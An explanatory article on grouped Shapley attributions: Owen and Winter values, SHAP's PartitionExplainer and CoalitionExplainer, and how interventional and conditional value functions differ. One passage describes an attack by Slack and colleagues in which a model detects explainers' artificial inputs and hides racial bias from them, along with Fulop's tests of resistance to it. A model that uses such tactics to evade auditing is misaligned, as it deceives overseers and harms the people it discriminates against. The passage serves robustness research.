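Even without independence, merging groups can only reduce the variety of hybrids in the calculation, because a coarser partition has fewer sets of whole groups, all of which also exist in the finer one. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the finer partition's distribution of hybrids already covers the distribution that remains after each merger. In the extreme case, a single group containing every feature needs no hybrids and receives the whole difference between the prediction and its average.

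### Experiments with nearly identical features

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested stability on simulated data with three features. They drew a hidden variable $Z$ uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, then set $x_1$ to $Z$ plus a little noise and $x_2$ to $\sqrt2\sin(\pi Z/4)$, which is nearly linear in $Z$, plus a little noise. The third feature, $x_3$, was independent of the other two, and the outcome was $3x_2x_3$ plus noise. The true function does not use $x_1$, but a trained model can use $x_1$ in place of $x_2$ with little loss of accuracy.

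Two models were trained on the same 25,000 cases, one with XGBoost and the other with a standard gradient boosting program. Both methods add up many small decision trees. The models' predictions differed by a root-mean-square distance of about 0.09, or 6.5% of the typical size of a prediction. The XGBoost model barely used $x_1$, while the other relied on it heavily.

Miroshnikov and colleagues then computed interventional values for 1,000 cases, using 1,000 background cases. Between the models, the values differed by 0.181 for $x_1$ and 0.186 for $x_2$, about twice the distance between the predictions. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ formed one group, their joint values differed by only 0.052.

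The paper gives a distance of 0.49 for the other group, which contains only $x_3$. This can't be right, because the two group values add up to the prediction minus its average, which limits the distance to at most about $0.09+0.052=0.142$. Miroshnikov and colleagues also write that the group distances are about half the distance between the models, which suggests that the figure should be 0.049.

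In a second experiment, they trained five XGBoost models with identical settings, each on data with a different amount of noise in the first two features. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between each model and the true function on a mixture of the five kinds of data.

| Noise setting in training | Predictions | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ | Joint value of $\{x_1,x_2\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
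| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

All five models predict about equally well, but their single-feature values differ greatly from those of the true function. The largest difference is 0.682, which is about half the typical size of a prediction and ten times the corresponding distance between predictions. The joint values are within 0.044 of the true function's, and the values for $x_3$ are within 0.036.

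The first row is more extreme than the paper's description of it. Miroshnikov and colleagues write that the model trained without noise treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ similarly. Under the true function, $x_2$ has a credit of $\tfrac32x_2x_3$, with a typical size of about 0.685, and $x_1$ has none. An even split would move about 0.34 from $x_2$ to $x_1$, as in the second row. A difference of 0.68 suggests that nearly all of the pair's credit went to $x_1$ in the first model. Without noise, either feature determines the other exactly, so the model could not learn from the training data which one the true function uses.

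These experiments show that ordinary training can produce the instability without a specially constructed formula. They are less informative about grouping, because the third feature was independent of the pair by design and the theorem already guaranteed stable joint values, apart from sampling error. It is harder to say what happens when the groups are only roughly independent.

### The credit card data

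Miroshnikov and colleagues took up that question with the data on credit card clients, using the same 20 features they had used to show that bill amounts rank higher as a group. They trained one model with gradient boosting and another with CatBoost, which also combines decision trees. They trained both models on 27,000 clients and tested them on 3,000. The models were almost equally accurate. Given one client who defaulted and one who did not, the CatBoost model gave the higher risk to the defaulter 80.1% of the time, and the gradient boosting model did so 79.5% of the time.

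They built a tree of features based on mutual information and cut it at four heights, which produced partitions with 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups. For each partition, they computed interventional joint values and divided them among the members with the two-step Shapley value. This gives each feature its Shapley value in a game among the members of its own group, plus an equal share of the rest of the group's joint value. The members' values add up to the joint value, so the single-feature and group results are directly comparable.

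In all four partitions, the two models differed less in their values across all groups than in their values across all single features. With six groups, the distance between the group values was about equal to the distance between the models' predictions, which is the limit for independent groups. As one set of four features was merged into larger groups in the coarser partitions, the distance between the models' values for its group stayed roughly level, below the distance between their predictions. The distance between the single-feature values in that group rose above the distance between the predictions.

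Miroshnikov and colleagues attribute the improvement to weaker dependence between the groups, which is plausible, but having fewer groups would tend to have a similar effect on its own. With a single group, the group value is the prediction minus its average, so the two models' group values must differ by almost exactly as much as their predictions, however dependent the features are. Summing the values of a group's members also lets differences in opposite directions cancel. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would have separated these effects from the effect of grouping dependent features, but Miroshnikov and colleagues do not report one.

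The groups were also far from independent. On a dependence measure that runs from 0 (independent) to 1, the cut that produced 12 groups allowed a score of about 0.5 between groups, and the cut that produced six allowed about 0.2. Miroshnikov and colleagues acknowledge that with 12 groups the interventional joint values are only "crude approximants" of the conditional ones. They note that the instability was milder here than in the simulations because the features were less dependent and the two models were of a similar type.

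More importantly, these experiments compare the interventional values of different models, and none compares interventional joint values with conditional ones. Equality of the two value functions implies stability, but interventional values can be stable without equalling the conditional ones. In the linear example with $r=0.4$, two models with nearly the same coefficients would both have interventional credits of about 2 and 3, but conditional credits of about 3 and 2.

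With only a few groups, it is feasible to compute each group's credit under both value functions and compare the results, for example with shapr. If the results are close, the choice of value function matters little for that model and those cases. If they differ, the cause may be dependence between the groups or errors in the estimated conditional distribution, and the size of the gap alone does not show which.

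## Dividing a group's credit among its members with the Owen value

A joint group value does not show which members earned the credit. In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen studied the same problem for players who agree in advance to act in groups. Such agreements can greatly change a player's influence. In the parliament from the first section, any two of the three parties have a majority, and each party has a Shapley value of 1/3. Suppose A and B form an alliance and always join a coalition together. If C joins first, it can't pass anything, and if it joins last, A and B already have a majority. C's share therefore falls to zero, and A and B get 1/2 each.

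Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had introduced games with fixed groups three years earlier. In their solution, each group divides only what it can produce by itself. In the three-feature example, the model is $x_2x_3$, $x_1$ is a copy of $x_2$, and there are 6 units of credit to divide. Neither the pair $\{x_1,x_2\}$ nor $x_3$ produces anything alone, so their solution would assign none of the 6 units. In Owen's version, the groups also cooperate with one another, and his value divides the whole result.

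### Owen's axioms

Owen derived his value from five axioms, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists. Three of them are nearly the same as Shapley's: the credits add up to the total, a feature that adds nothing gets zero, and the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each. The other two replace Shapley's symmetry axiom:

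- Symmetry within groups: two features in the same group get the same credit if they add the same amount to every set containing neither of them.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups get the same total credit if they add the same amount to every set of other groups.

*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) states that the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, notes that other rules also satisfy the axioms if symmetry applies only within groups. For example, a rule could let the groups arrive in a fixed order and shuffle only the members within each group. If the pair always came before $x_3$, this rule would give all 6 units to $x_3$ and still satisfy the other four axioms.

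The Owen value does not satisfy Shapley's original symmetry axiom. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to methods for dividing credit, proves this with a game identical to the parliament. Any two of the three players are interchangeable, but the one outside the group gets nothing. This makes sense for parties that have formed an alliance, but features do not form alliances, so in a model explanation the difference in credit comes from the analyst's decision to group two of them.

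### The formula and its two-step form

Let feature $j$ belong to group $B_k$, one of $G$ groups in the partition $\mathcal P$. For a set $R$ of other groups, let $Q_R$ stand for all the features in them. The Owen value of $j$ is

$$\psi_j=\sum_{R\subseteq\mathcal P\setminus\{B_k\}}\;\sum_{T\subseteq B_k\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|R|!\,(G-|R|-1)!}{G!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(|B_k|-|T|-1)!}{|B_k|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{j\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\bigr].$$

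The bracketed term is what $j$ adds when the groups in $R$ and the members $T$ of its own group are already known. The first fraction is the Shapley weight for groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for features within $B_k$. Every other group is either entirely known or entirely absent.

Like the ordinary Shapley value, the Owen value of feature $j$ is the average amount $j$ adds when it arrives in a random order, but the members of each group must arrive consecutively. Shuffling the groups, and then the members within each group, produces such an order. If every feature forms its own group, or all features belong to one group, every order is allowed and the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

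The same numbers also come from a two-step calculation. The first step finds what the group's joint value would be if only the members in $T$ existed:

$$w_k(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq\mathcal P\setminus\{B_k\}}\frac{|R|!\,(G-|R|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup T)-v(Q_R)\bigr].$$

The second step treats $w_k$ as the value function of a new game among the members of $B_k$ and computes their Shapley values. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) therefore describes Owen values as "Shapley values of Shapley values".

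### Members' credits add up to the joint value

The second step divides $w_k(B_k)-w_k(\emptyset)$ among the members. Since $w_k(B_k)$ is the joint group value and $w_k(\emptyset)$ is zero, the members' Owen values add up to the joint group value. This is called the quotient game property. Ordinary Shapley values lack it. In the three-feature example, the conditional credits of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 2, but their joint group value is 3.

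Sussek and Heindorf needed this property to explain models that make predictions about networks changing over time. The inputs are events, each linking two nodes at a particular time. They first give credit to whole events and then divide each event's credit among its features, its timestamp and the node it came from. With ordinary Shapley values, the detailed explanation could contradict the one for whole events. Giving timestamps their own credit also helped them find that a widely used implementation of one such model extracted timestamps incorrectly.

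Naudot and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary, joint and Owen values with a simple fraud classifier trained on synthetic data. Three of its signals concern the login: a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN. Grouping these three under the Owen value changed the individual signals' credit. Treating them as a single player gave the group's contribution but not each signal's share. Naudot and colleagues recommend ordinary values for finding the signals to which a model is most sensitive, and Owen values when several signals form one source of evidence. The example has no known correct answer for judging the three methods.

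### The division within the pair

For the groups $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, four of the six orders keep the pair together. In each of them, all 6 units go to one feature:

| Order of arrival | Interventional: credit goes to | Conditional: credit goes to |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ |
| $x_2,x_1,x_3$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ |
| $x_3,x_1,x_2$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_3,x_2,x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |

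The Owen values are therefore $(0,3,3)$ with the interventional value function and $(1.5,1.5,3)$ with the conditional one. Both functions give the pair 3 units but divide them differently because, in the third order, $x_1$ arrives after $x_3$ and can stand in for $x_2$ only with the conditional function.

The two-step calculation locates the disagreement in a single number:

$$w(\{1\})=\tfrac12[v(1)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12[v(13)-v(3)],$$

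which is 0 under the interventional rule and 3 under the conditional one. Both rules give $w(\{2\})=3$ and $w(\{1,2\})=3$. Under the interventional rule, $x_1$ adds nothing in the second step, so $x_2$ gets all 3 units. Under the conditional rule, either feature is worth 3 alone and adds nothing to the other, so they share the credit equally.

The ordinary Shapley values were $(0,3,3)$ under the interventional rule and $(1,1,4)$ under the conditional rule. Grouping leaves the interventional credits unchanged here and moves one unit of conditional credit from $x_3$ to the pair. The conditional credit of $x_1$, which the model never uses, rises from 1 to 1.5. This slightly strengthens the objection that the conditional rule gives credit to an unused feature.

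Naudot and colleagues use a game with these conditional values to show how grouping affects when credit appears. Over all six orders, an average of 4 units appears when the second feature arrives and 2 when the third does. Over the four allowed orders, both averages are 3. The averages differ because grouping excludes the two orders that have $x_3$ between the twins.

### Why the choice of value function returns

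When the groups are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions agree on every set of whole groups. The Owen value also uses sets in which some members of a group are known and others are missing. For these sets, the two functions still treat the other groups alike, but they fill in the missing members of the split group differently. In the two-step form, they agree on $w_k(\emptyset)$ and $w_k(B_k)$ but can disagree on $w_k(S)$ for any nonempty proper subset $S$ of $B_k$.

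In the blood pressure example, dividing the credit between the two grouped readings with the interventional rule requires hybrids that combine one patient's systolic reading with another's diastolic reading. This brings back some of the impossible inputs that grouping had removed.

Grouping does not change the single-feature credits if the groups are independent and the model is additive across them. What a feature adds then depends only on the known members of its own group, as in the proof by Jullum and colleagues. The Owen value and the ordinary Shapley value both put those members in random order, so they give the feature the same credit. Any disagreement between the value functions is therefore the same size as it was without groups.

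In a related result on stability, Miroshnikov and colleagues conclude that models with similar predictions have similar conditional Owen values, as is also true of conditional Shapley values. For interventional values with independent groups, their bound on a feature's credit has one term that depends on the model's outputs for real cases and others that depend on its outputs for hybrids, which keep some members of the feature's group and redraw the rest. The hybrid terms are unnecessary if the feature is alone in its group or if the group's members are independent of one another.

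Grouping removes the instability that comes from mixing independent groups, but not the instability that comes from splitting a group of dependent features. The model $10(x_1-x_2)$ from the previous section shows that large differences can occur, which the limit alone does not prove. Its predictions are close to zero, but because it is additive, its interventional Owen values are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$ even when the two features form a group.

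A user who wants single-feature credits therefore still faces the original choice, on a smaller scale. In the three-feature example, an auditor checking whether the model uses $x_1$ would want the credit of 0, and a researcher deciding which of two equivalent measurements to collect would want the credit of 1.5.

### Other ways to divide the credit

Kamijo's two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues used for the credit card data, differs from the Owen value. It first gives each member its Shapley value within the group, ignoring the other groups, and then divides the rest of the group's credit equally among the members.

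In the three-feature example, the pair produces nothing alone, so the two-step Shapley value splits the pair's credit equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the credits are $(1.5,1.5,3)$ under both value functions. This avoids the choice between value functions here, but the interventional version now gives 1.5 units to a feature that adds nothing to any set. The agreement also depends on $x_3$ having a mean of 0. If the mean were 1, the two-step Shapley values would be $(1,3,2)$ under the interventional rule and $(2,2,2)$ under the conditional one, and the Owen values would be $(0,4,2)$ and $(2,2,2)$.

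Other alternatives use the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 for measuring voting power. It averages what a player adds to each set of the other players, weighting every set equally. It equals the Shapley value when there are one or two players, but with more players the credits may not add up to the total. In the parliament without alliances, each party turns two of the four possible sets of other parties into a majority, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, and the three values add up to 3/2.

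The Banzhaf–Owen value applies this rule both between and within groups. *Necessary players and values* (2024) notes that it lacks the quotient game property. If we add another copy of $x_2$ to the pair in the three-feature example and use the conditional value function, the group of three copies has a joint value of 3. The Owen value gives each copy 1 unit, while the Banzhaf–Owen value gives each copy 0.75, which leaves 0.75 units of the group's credit unassigned.

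The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value, introduced by Alonso-Meijide and Fiestras-Janeiro in 2002, uses Banzhaf weights between groups and Shapley weights within them. This restores the property that the members' credits add up to their group's Banzhaf value. With three or more groups, however, the groups' values may not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

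The table compares the four methods. The last column gives the number of sets needed to compute every feature's credit exactly, for 50 features in five groups of ten.

| Method | Members add up to the group's value | All credits add up to the total | A feature that adds nothing gets zero | Sets to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | yes | yes | yes | 81,792 |
| Two-step Shapley | yes | yes | no | 5,142 |
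| Banzhaf–Owen | no | no | yes | 81,792 |
| Symmetric Banzhaf | yes | no | yes | 81,792 |

Ordinary Shapley values would require evaluating about $10^{15}$ sets of features. The Owen value requires far fewer because it splits only one group at a time, but it must still combine every subset of that group with every set of other groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues report that the computation for one feature is proportional to $2^{G+|B_k|}$. The two-step Shapley value takes less computation because it splits a group only when all other groups are absent, and it can reuse the joint values.

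The Owen value is usually the best of the four for explaining predictions. It is the only one that satisfies all three conditions in the table, and both Banzhaf versions can assign too little or too much total credit for a prediction. The two-step Shapley value saves computation, but it is a poor choice for checking whether a model uses a particular feature.

### Estimating Owen values for large groups

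Exact computation soon becomes impossible. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups, where even the joint values require about a billion sets. The paper therefore estimates interventional Owen values by random sampling. For feature $j$ in group $B_k$, each round has four steps:

1. Draw a set of other groups, by first picking its size at random from 0 to $G-1$ and then picking a random set of that size.
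2. Draw a set of other members of $B_k$ in the same way, with a size from 0 to $|B_k|-1$.
3. Pick a background case from the data.
4. Run the model on two hybrids. Both take the target case's values for the features drawn in steps 1 and 2. The first takes all other values from the background case, and the second does the same except that it uses the target case's value for $j$. Record the second output minus the first.

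The estimate is the average of these differences over $K$ rounds. Drawing the sets and the background case together keeps the number of model runs proportional to $K$. Drawing $K$ sets and averaging each over $K$ background cases would make that number grow with $K^2$, without making the error shrink any faster.

On average, the estimate equals the true interventional Owen value. After $K$ rounds, its root-mean-square error is the standard deviation of a single difference divided by $\sqrt K$. Suppose in the three-feature example $x_2$ is equally often 2 and −2, and $x_3$ is equally often 3 and −3. A single difference for $x_2$ then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 7.9, so the typical error is about 0.8 after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000. Every difference for $x_1$ is zero because the model doesn't use $x_1$. The paper reports that the error fell at the predicted rate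 in experiments on synthetic data.

A small set of background cases limits the accuracy of the estimate. With more rounds over the same cases, the estimate approaches the Owen value for that sample, which may differ from the value for the whole population. Only more background cases reduce this difference. The two-step Shapley value needs a separate algorithm because one of its terms involves only sets inside the group.

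Sussek and Heindorf instead base their sampling on the two-step form. To divide one event's credit, they draw $k$ sets of other events and $l$ sets of the event's own features, and run the model on all $k\times l$ combinations. For each set of features, they estimate $w_k(T)$ by averaging over the sets of other events. They then estimate the features' credits with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of sets. The number of model runs grows with $k\times l$ rather than exponentially with the number of events and features. They fill in absent features with averages, so the credits also depend on that choice.

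These methods take little compute because it is easy to build a hybrid from two cases. Conditional Owen values still require estimating how the absent features depend on the known ones. This is easier when the groups are independent, because the known members of a group then carry information only about the rest of that group. With five independent groups of ten features, one would model the dependence among ten features at a time instead of all 50.

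## Nested groups and the SHAP partition explainer

The Owen value uses one layer of groups, but groups often contain smaller groups. Vidal-Puga (2002), in *Implementation of the Levels Structure Value*, gives the example of the European Parliament, where members belong to parties and parties with similar ideologies form larger alliances. In the car insurance data, personal information could likewise contain one group of facts about a customer's family and another about work. A partition tree records such a hierarchy. Its root holds all the features, each branch point splits a group into smaller ones, and each leaf is a single feature.

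### How credit moves down the tree

At the root, there are $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ units to divide. Suppose the root splits into two branches, $A$ and $B$. Branch $A$ can arrive before $B$ or after it, so its credit is the average of what it adds in the two cases:

$$\tfrac12[v(A)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12[v(N)-v(B)].$$

Branch $B$ gets the rest. If $A$ splits into $A_1$ and $A_2$, the explainer repeats the division inside $A$, once with $B$ absent and once with $B$ present, and averages the results. It continues this way down to the single features.

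Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a short recursion for trees with two branches at every branching. Let $\Omega_i(Q,T)$ be feature $i$'s share of what group $T$ adds when the features in $Q$ are already known. If $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and $i$ belongs to $T_1$, then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1).$$

When $T$ contains only $i$, its share is $v(Q\cup\{i\})-v(Q)$. The credit of feature $i$ is $\Omega_i(\emptyset,N)$. On the path from the root to a feature, every sibling branch is therefore either entirely present or absent. If a node has more than two branches, the possible sets of siblings get the usual Shapley weights instead of one half each.

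Take four features and the tree $((1,2),(3,4))$. The ordinary Shapley value measures what feature 1 adds in eight contexts, and the tree keeps four of them:

| Features already known | Weight in the Shapley value | Weight in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 2, 4 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

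The credit of feature 1 is then

$$\tfrac14\bigl\{[v(1)-v(\emptyset)]+[v(12)-v(2)]+[v(134)-v(34)]+[v(1234)-v(234)]\bigr\}.$$

Adding the matching expression for feature 2 cancels the terms for every set that splits the pair, leaving the pair's joint value. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that credits add up this way at every branching, as long as the underlying rule distributes the whole total. An explanation that stops at any level of the tree is therefore consistent with the more detailed ones below it.

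### The cost of a balanced tree

Splitting a group $T$ in a context $Q$ takes two new evaluations, $v(Q\cup T_1)$ and $v(Q\cup T_2)$, because $v(Q)$ and $v(Q\cup T)$ are already available. It also creates four smaller problems, since each of the two branches needs dividing with its sibling absent and with its sibling present. For a balanced tree with $d$ levels of branching, the number of evaluations is therefore

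$$a(d)=4a(d-1)+2,\qquad a(0)=0,$$

which gives $a(d)=\tfrac23(4^d-1)$. Such a tree has $M=2^d$ features, so $4^d=M^2$. Including $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$, the total is

$$\tfrac23(M^2-1)+2.$$

With four features this is 12 of the 16 possible sets. The four it leaves out each take one feature from each pair. With 16 features it is 172 sets out of 65,536. Rashid and colleagues call the cost exponential because it grows as $4^d$ in the depth of the tree, while SHAP's developers call it quadratic in the number of features. Both descriptions are correct. (The closed formula that Rashid and colleagues print has $4^{d-1}$ in place of $4^d$, but this doesn't affect the rate of growth.)

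The saving depends on the tree being balanced. If each split separates only one feature from the rest, the number of evaluations satisfies $b(M)=2b(M-1)+2$ and the total is $2^M$, so the explainer evaluates every possible set and saves nothing.

### Owen value or Winter value

Strictly speaking, this recursion produces Winter values, though the SHAP documentation calls them Owen values. Besner (2018) recounts in *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values* that Owen suggested the extension in 1977, because some members of a group might belong to the same clan and act together against the other members. Winter (1989) developed the idea in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* and showed that the resulting value extends both the Shapley and the Owen value.

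Like those two, the Winter value is a feature's average contribution over random orders of arrival. Vidal-Puga describes the permitted orders as those in which the members of every group, at every level, arrive consecutively. The tree $((1,2),(3,4))$ permits 8 of the 24 orders. It has only one layer of groups between the root and the single features, so its Winter value is the Owen value.

With more layers the two can differ. Consider the model

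$$f=\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)+x_4,$$

and suppose the first three features are all 6 for the target case and 0 throughout the data. Any one of them raises the maximum from 0 to 6, and the other two then add nothing. With the groups $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{4\}$, the Owen value gives each of the three features 2 units. If the tree also joins features 1 and 2 inside their group, the Winter values are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The three features are interchangeable, but a tree with two branches at every branching has to pair two of them and leave the third alone.

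Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, points out the mislabelling and suspects that it arose because game theorists often call Winter values "recursive Owen values". Someone who expects an Owen value might think that only one set of groups affects the result, when every branching does.

### PartitionExplainer and its budget

SHAP implements the recursion in PartitionExplainer, which takes a model and a masker, a function that fills in absent features. For tabular data, SHAP provides a masker that also stores the tree. By default it builds the tree by clustering correlated features, but users can supply their own. The masker fills in absent features from background cases, as the interventional value function does. It averages over at most 100 background cases unless the user changes the limit, so explaining one prediction from 16 features can take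 17,200 model runs.

PartitionExplainer also has an evaluation budget, which defaults to 500 sets in an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*. A balanced tree with 16 features fits within that budget, but one with 32 features needs 684 sets. The algorithm therefore starts with the splits that look most important. It ranks each branch in each context by how much it changes the prediction, multiplied by the context's weight. This can miss a group whose members have large effects in opposite directions, because the group as a whole hardly changes the prediction.

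When the budget runs out, the software divides any credit still on an internal node of the tree equally among the features below that node. In the three-feature example, the model is $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$ is a copy of $x_2$. With the tree $((1,2),3)$, the complete calculation uses all eight sets and gives interventional credits of $(0,3,3)$. A budget of four sets covers only the split at the root, so the pair's 3 units are divided equally and the final credits are $(1.5,1.5,3)$. Feature $x_1$ gets credit even though the model doesn't use it and the masker is interventional.

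The `fixed_context` setting makes the calculation faster still by treating each sibling branch as always absent or always present. The number of evaluations then grows in proportion to the number of features. The joint effect of the branches stays on the internal nodes, with a plus or minus sign, and is spread over the features at the end. In the same example, the credits are $(2,2,2)$ with siblings always absent and $(-2,4,4)$ with siblings always present. By default, the older code averages over both.

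This sharing makes sense for text and images, where neighbouring words or pixels often belong together. An older version of SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook warns that sharing can be undesirable for tables. SHAP therefore defaults to its Exact or Permutation explainer for tabular data. Both can follow a partition tree without leaving credit on internal nodes, and all three explainers give the same values with an unlimited budget.

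### Does the tree account for correlations?

The SHAP documentation makes the stronger claim that, with PartitionExplainer, correlations are "accounted for" if the tree groups correlated features together. Here, "accounted for" means that a group's total credit does not depend on how the model behaves when the correlations inside the group are broken.

This holds for the group's total, which never depends on a set containing only some of the group's members. With the tree $((1,2),3)$, the pair's total is therefore 3 for both $x_2x_3$ and the earlier model $h=x_2x_3+10(x_1-x_2)$, but the split between the twins still relies on impossible inputs.

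The claim does not cover dependence between branches. Suppose the tree is $((1,3),2)$, which puts the twins in different branches:

| Model and value function | Tree $((1,2),3)$: credit of $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and of $x_3$ | Tree $((1,3),2)$: credit of $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2x_3$, interventional | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| $h$, interventional | 3 and 3 | 23 and −17 |
| Either model, conditional | 3 and 3 | 6 and 0 |

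With the second tree, even the group totals depend on hybrids in which $x_1\neq x_2$. The two models make the same prediction for every possible case but have very different interventional totals. The interventional and conditional totals also differ. A clustering algorithm would not separate perfectly correlated features, but real data usually has some dependence left between branches, and every branching breaks it.

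According to its documentation, the masker differs from a simpler one in that it respects the hierarchical structure of the data. The hierarchy determines which features are absent together, but does not affect the values that replace them. The masker copies all the replacement values from the same background case, so it preserves their dependence on one another but ignores their dependence on the features that are present. PartitionExplainer is therefore an interventional method when used with this masker.

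The documentation's claim that the tree gives the same credits as ordinary Shapley values for linear models also relies on the same fact. The claim is correct under the interventional rule, because a feature in a linear model then adds the same amount in every context, but it can fail under the conditional rule. For example, if three features are copies of one another and the model returns one of them, with a value of 6 and an average of 0, the conditional Shapley values are 2 each, while the tree $((1,2),3)$ gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

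PartitionExplainer accepts any masking function, so a user can choose the value function separately from the tree. If the masking function drew absent features from an estimate of their conditional distribution, the same recursion would produce conditional Winter values.

### When the value functions agree on a tree

Miroshnikov and colleagues extend their agreement theorem to trees of nested groups. If cutting the tree at some height produces mutually independent groups, then each of these groups, and every larger group they form higher up, receives the same credit under the interventional and conditional value functions. The result holds for any model.

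The proof follows the recursion, in which the credit of a group at or above the cut depends only on sets made up of whole groups from the cut. The two value functions agree on those sets, as they do for a single partition. Since credits add up at every branching, summing the credits of a group's members gives the same group credit. The stability of joint values across similar models also carries over.

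Below the cut there is no such guarantee, because the recursion starts to split groups of dependent features, as the Owen value does.

The theorem also assumes a complete calculation down to the cut. In the three-feature example with siblings always absent, `fixed_context` leaves all 6 units at the root and divides them equally among the features, so the pair gets 4 instead of 3. When the groups are only roughly independent, the two functions can also give different totals, as they did in the linear model with two correlated groups.

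### How the tree values perform in tests

Fulop compared tree values with ordinary Shapley values for 100 cases from California house price data, using a model with eight features. The two were close in most cases. A newer notebook, SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, offers the explanation that the tree always measures what a feature adds when all others are absent and when all others are present, and that these two amounts bound its credit. However, they do not always bound it. In the parliament from the first section, a party adds nothing when it arrives first or last, yet it has a positive Shapley value, which an alliance between the other two parties reduces to zero. The close match in the housing data may be due more to that model than to the tree method.

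Fulop also tested whether using fewer hybrids makes explanations harder to manipulate. In a 2020 attack published by Slack and colleagues, a model detects the unusual inputs that explainers create and makes unbiased predictions for them, while discriminating on real cases. Fulop applied the attack to data on criminal defendants in Florida, using a model whose predictions for real defendants depended only on race. KernelExplainer, SHAP's sampling method for arbitrary models, gave large credits to several other features and concealed the bias. PartitionExplainer revealed the role of race but also gave large credits to some irrelevant features. A tree that Fulop designed by hand reduced those credits. Results on German credit data were similar.

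These results suggest that keeping related features together makes hybrids look more like real data. However, Fulop judged the results from plots of 100 explanations and tested only one attack, which was designed for other explainers. An attacker who knew the tree could train the detector on the hybrids that PartitionExplainer creates. Fulop warns that the experiment does not guarantee robustness against other attacks.

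### CoalitionExplainer

PartitionExplainer requires every split in its tree to have two branches, which often doesn't match what people know about their data. Fulop therefore developed a method for trees with any number of branches at each split. SHAP's developers added it as CoalitionExplainer in June 2025 and in October fixed a problem with how it builds trees, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

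Users describe the tree as a nested dictionary of named groups. One housing example in the notebook puts four features under house characteristics and the other four under area, which it divides into location and neighbours. This tree requires 52 of the 256 possible feature sets. Users can also put interchangeable features in the same group. In the model with the maximum, grouping the three features together would give each of them 2 units.

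A branching with $K$ branches has $2^K$ combinations of present and absent branches, so the amount of computation rises quickly if a group has many direct members. With no groups, the method computes ordinary Shapley values. In the notebook's checks, CoalitionExplainer reproduced the values of ExactExplainer without groups and those of PartitionExplainer with a binary tree.

CoalitionExplainer was slower in both cases. For 100 houses without groups, it took 24.8 seconds, compared with 10.1 for ExactExplainer. With the binary tree, it took 5.0 seconds, compared with 2.1 for PartitionExplainer with the tree computed in advance. The notebook also reports about four seconds for each of two custom trees, but the code for those runs calls PartitionExplainer, so the times may not apply to CoalitionExplainer. In the version that Fulop describes, the method cannot stop early when a budget runs out,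 and long paths through the tree use a lot of memory. It suits a shallow tree with meaningful groups better than a deep one.

CoalitionExplainer changes which sets of features are evaluated, but with the notebook's masker it still fills in absent features from background data. A tree based on expert knowledge can keep more dependent features together, but it does not make the method conditional.

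### Trees that follow the contents of an image

For images, the budget matters much more. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 features, and a complete calculation on a balanced tree would take about 1.7 billion evaluations. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, the algorithm can make about 500 splits. All the pixels in an undivided region get the same credit, so the tree determines which shapes can appear in the explanation.

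PartitionExplainer cuts an image into rectangles, halving each one along its longer side regardless of what the picture shows. Isolating an object with a curved outline can take many cuts. Rashid and colleagues' method, ShapBPT, builds the tree from the image instead. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest score on

$$\text{squared colour range}\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

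where all three quantities refer to the merged region. This favours regions of uniform colour and compact shape, and the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. ShapBPT then applies the same recursion as PartitionExplainer from the top down, spending its budget on the regions that appear most important.

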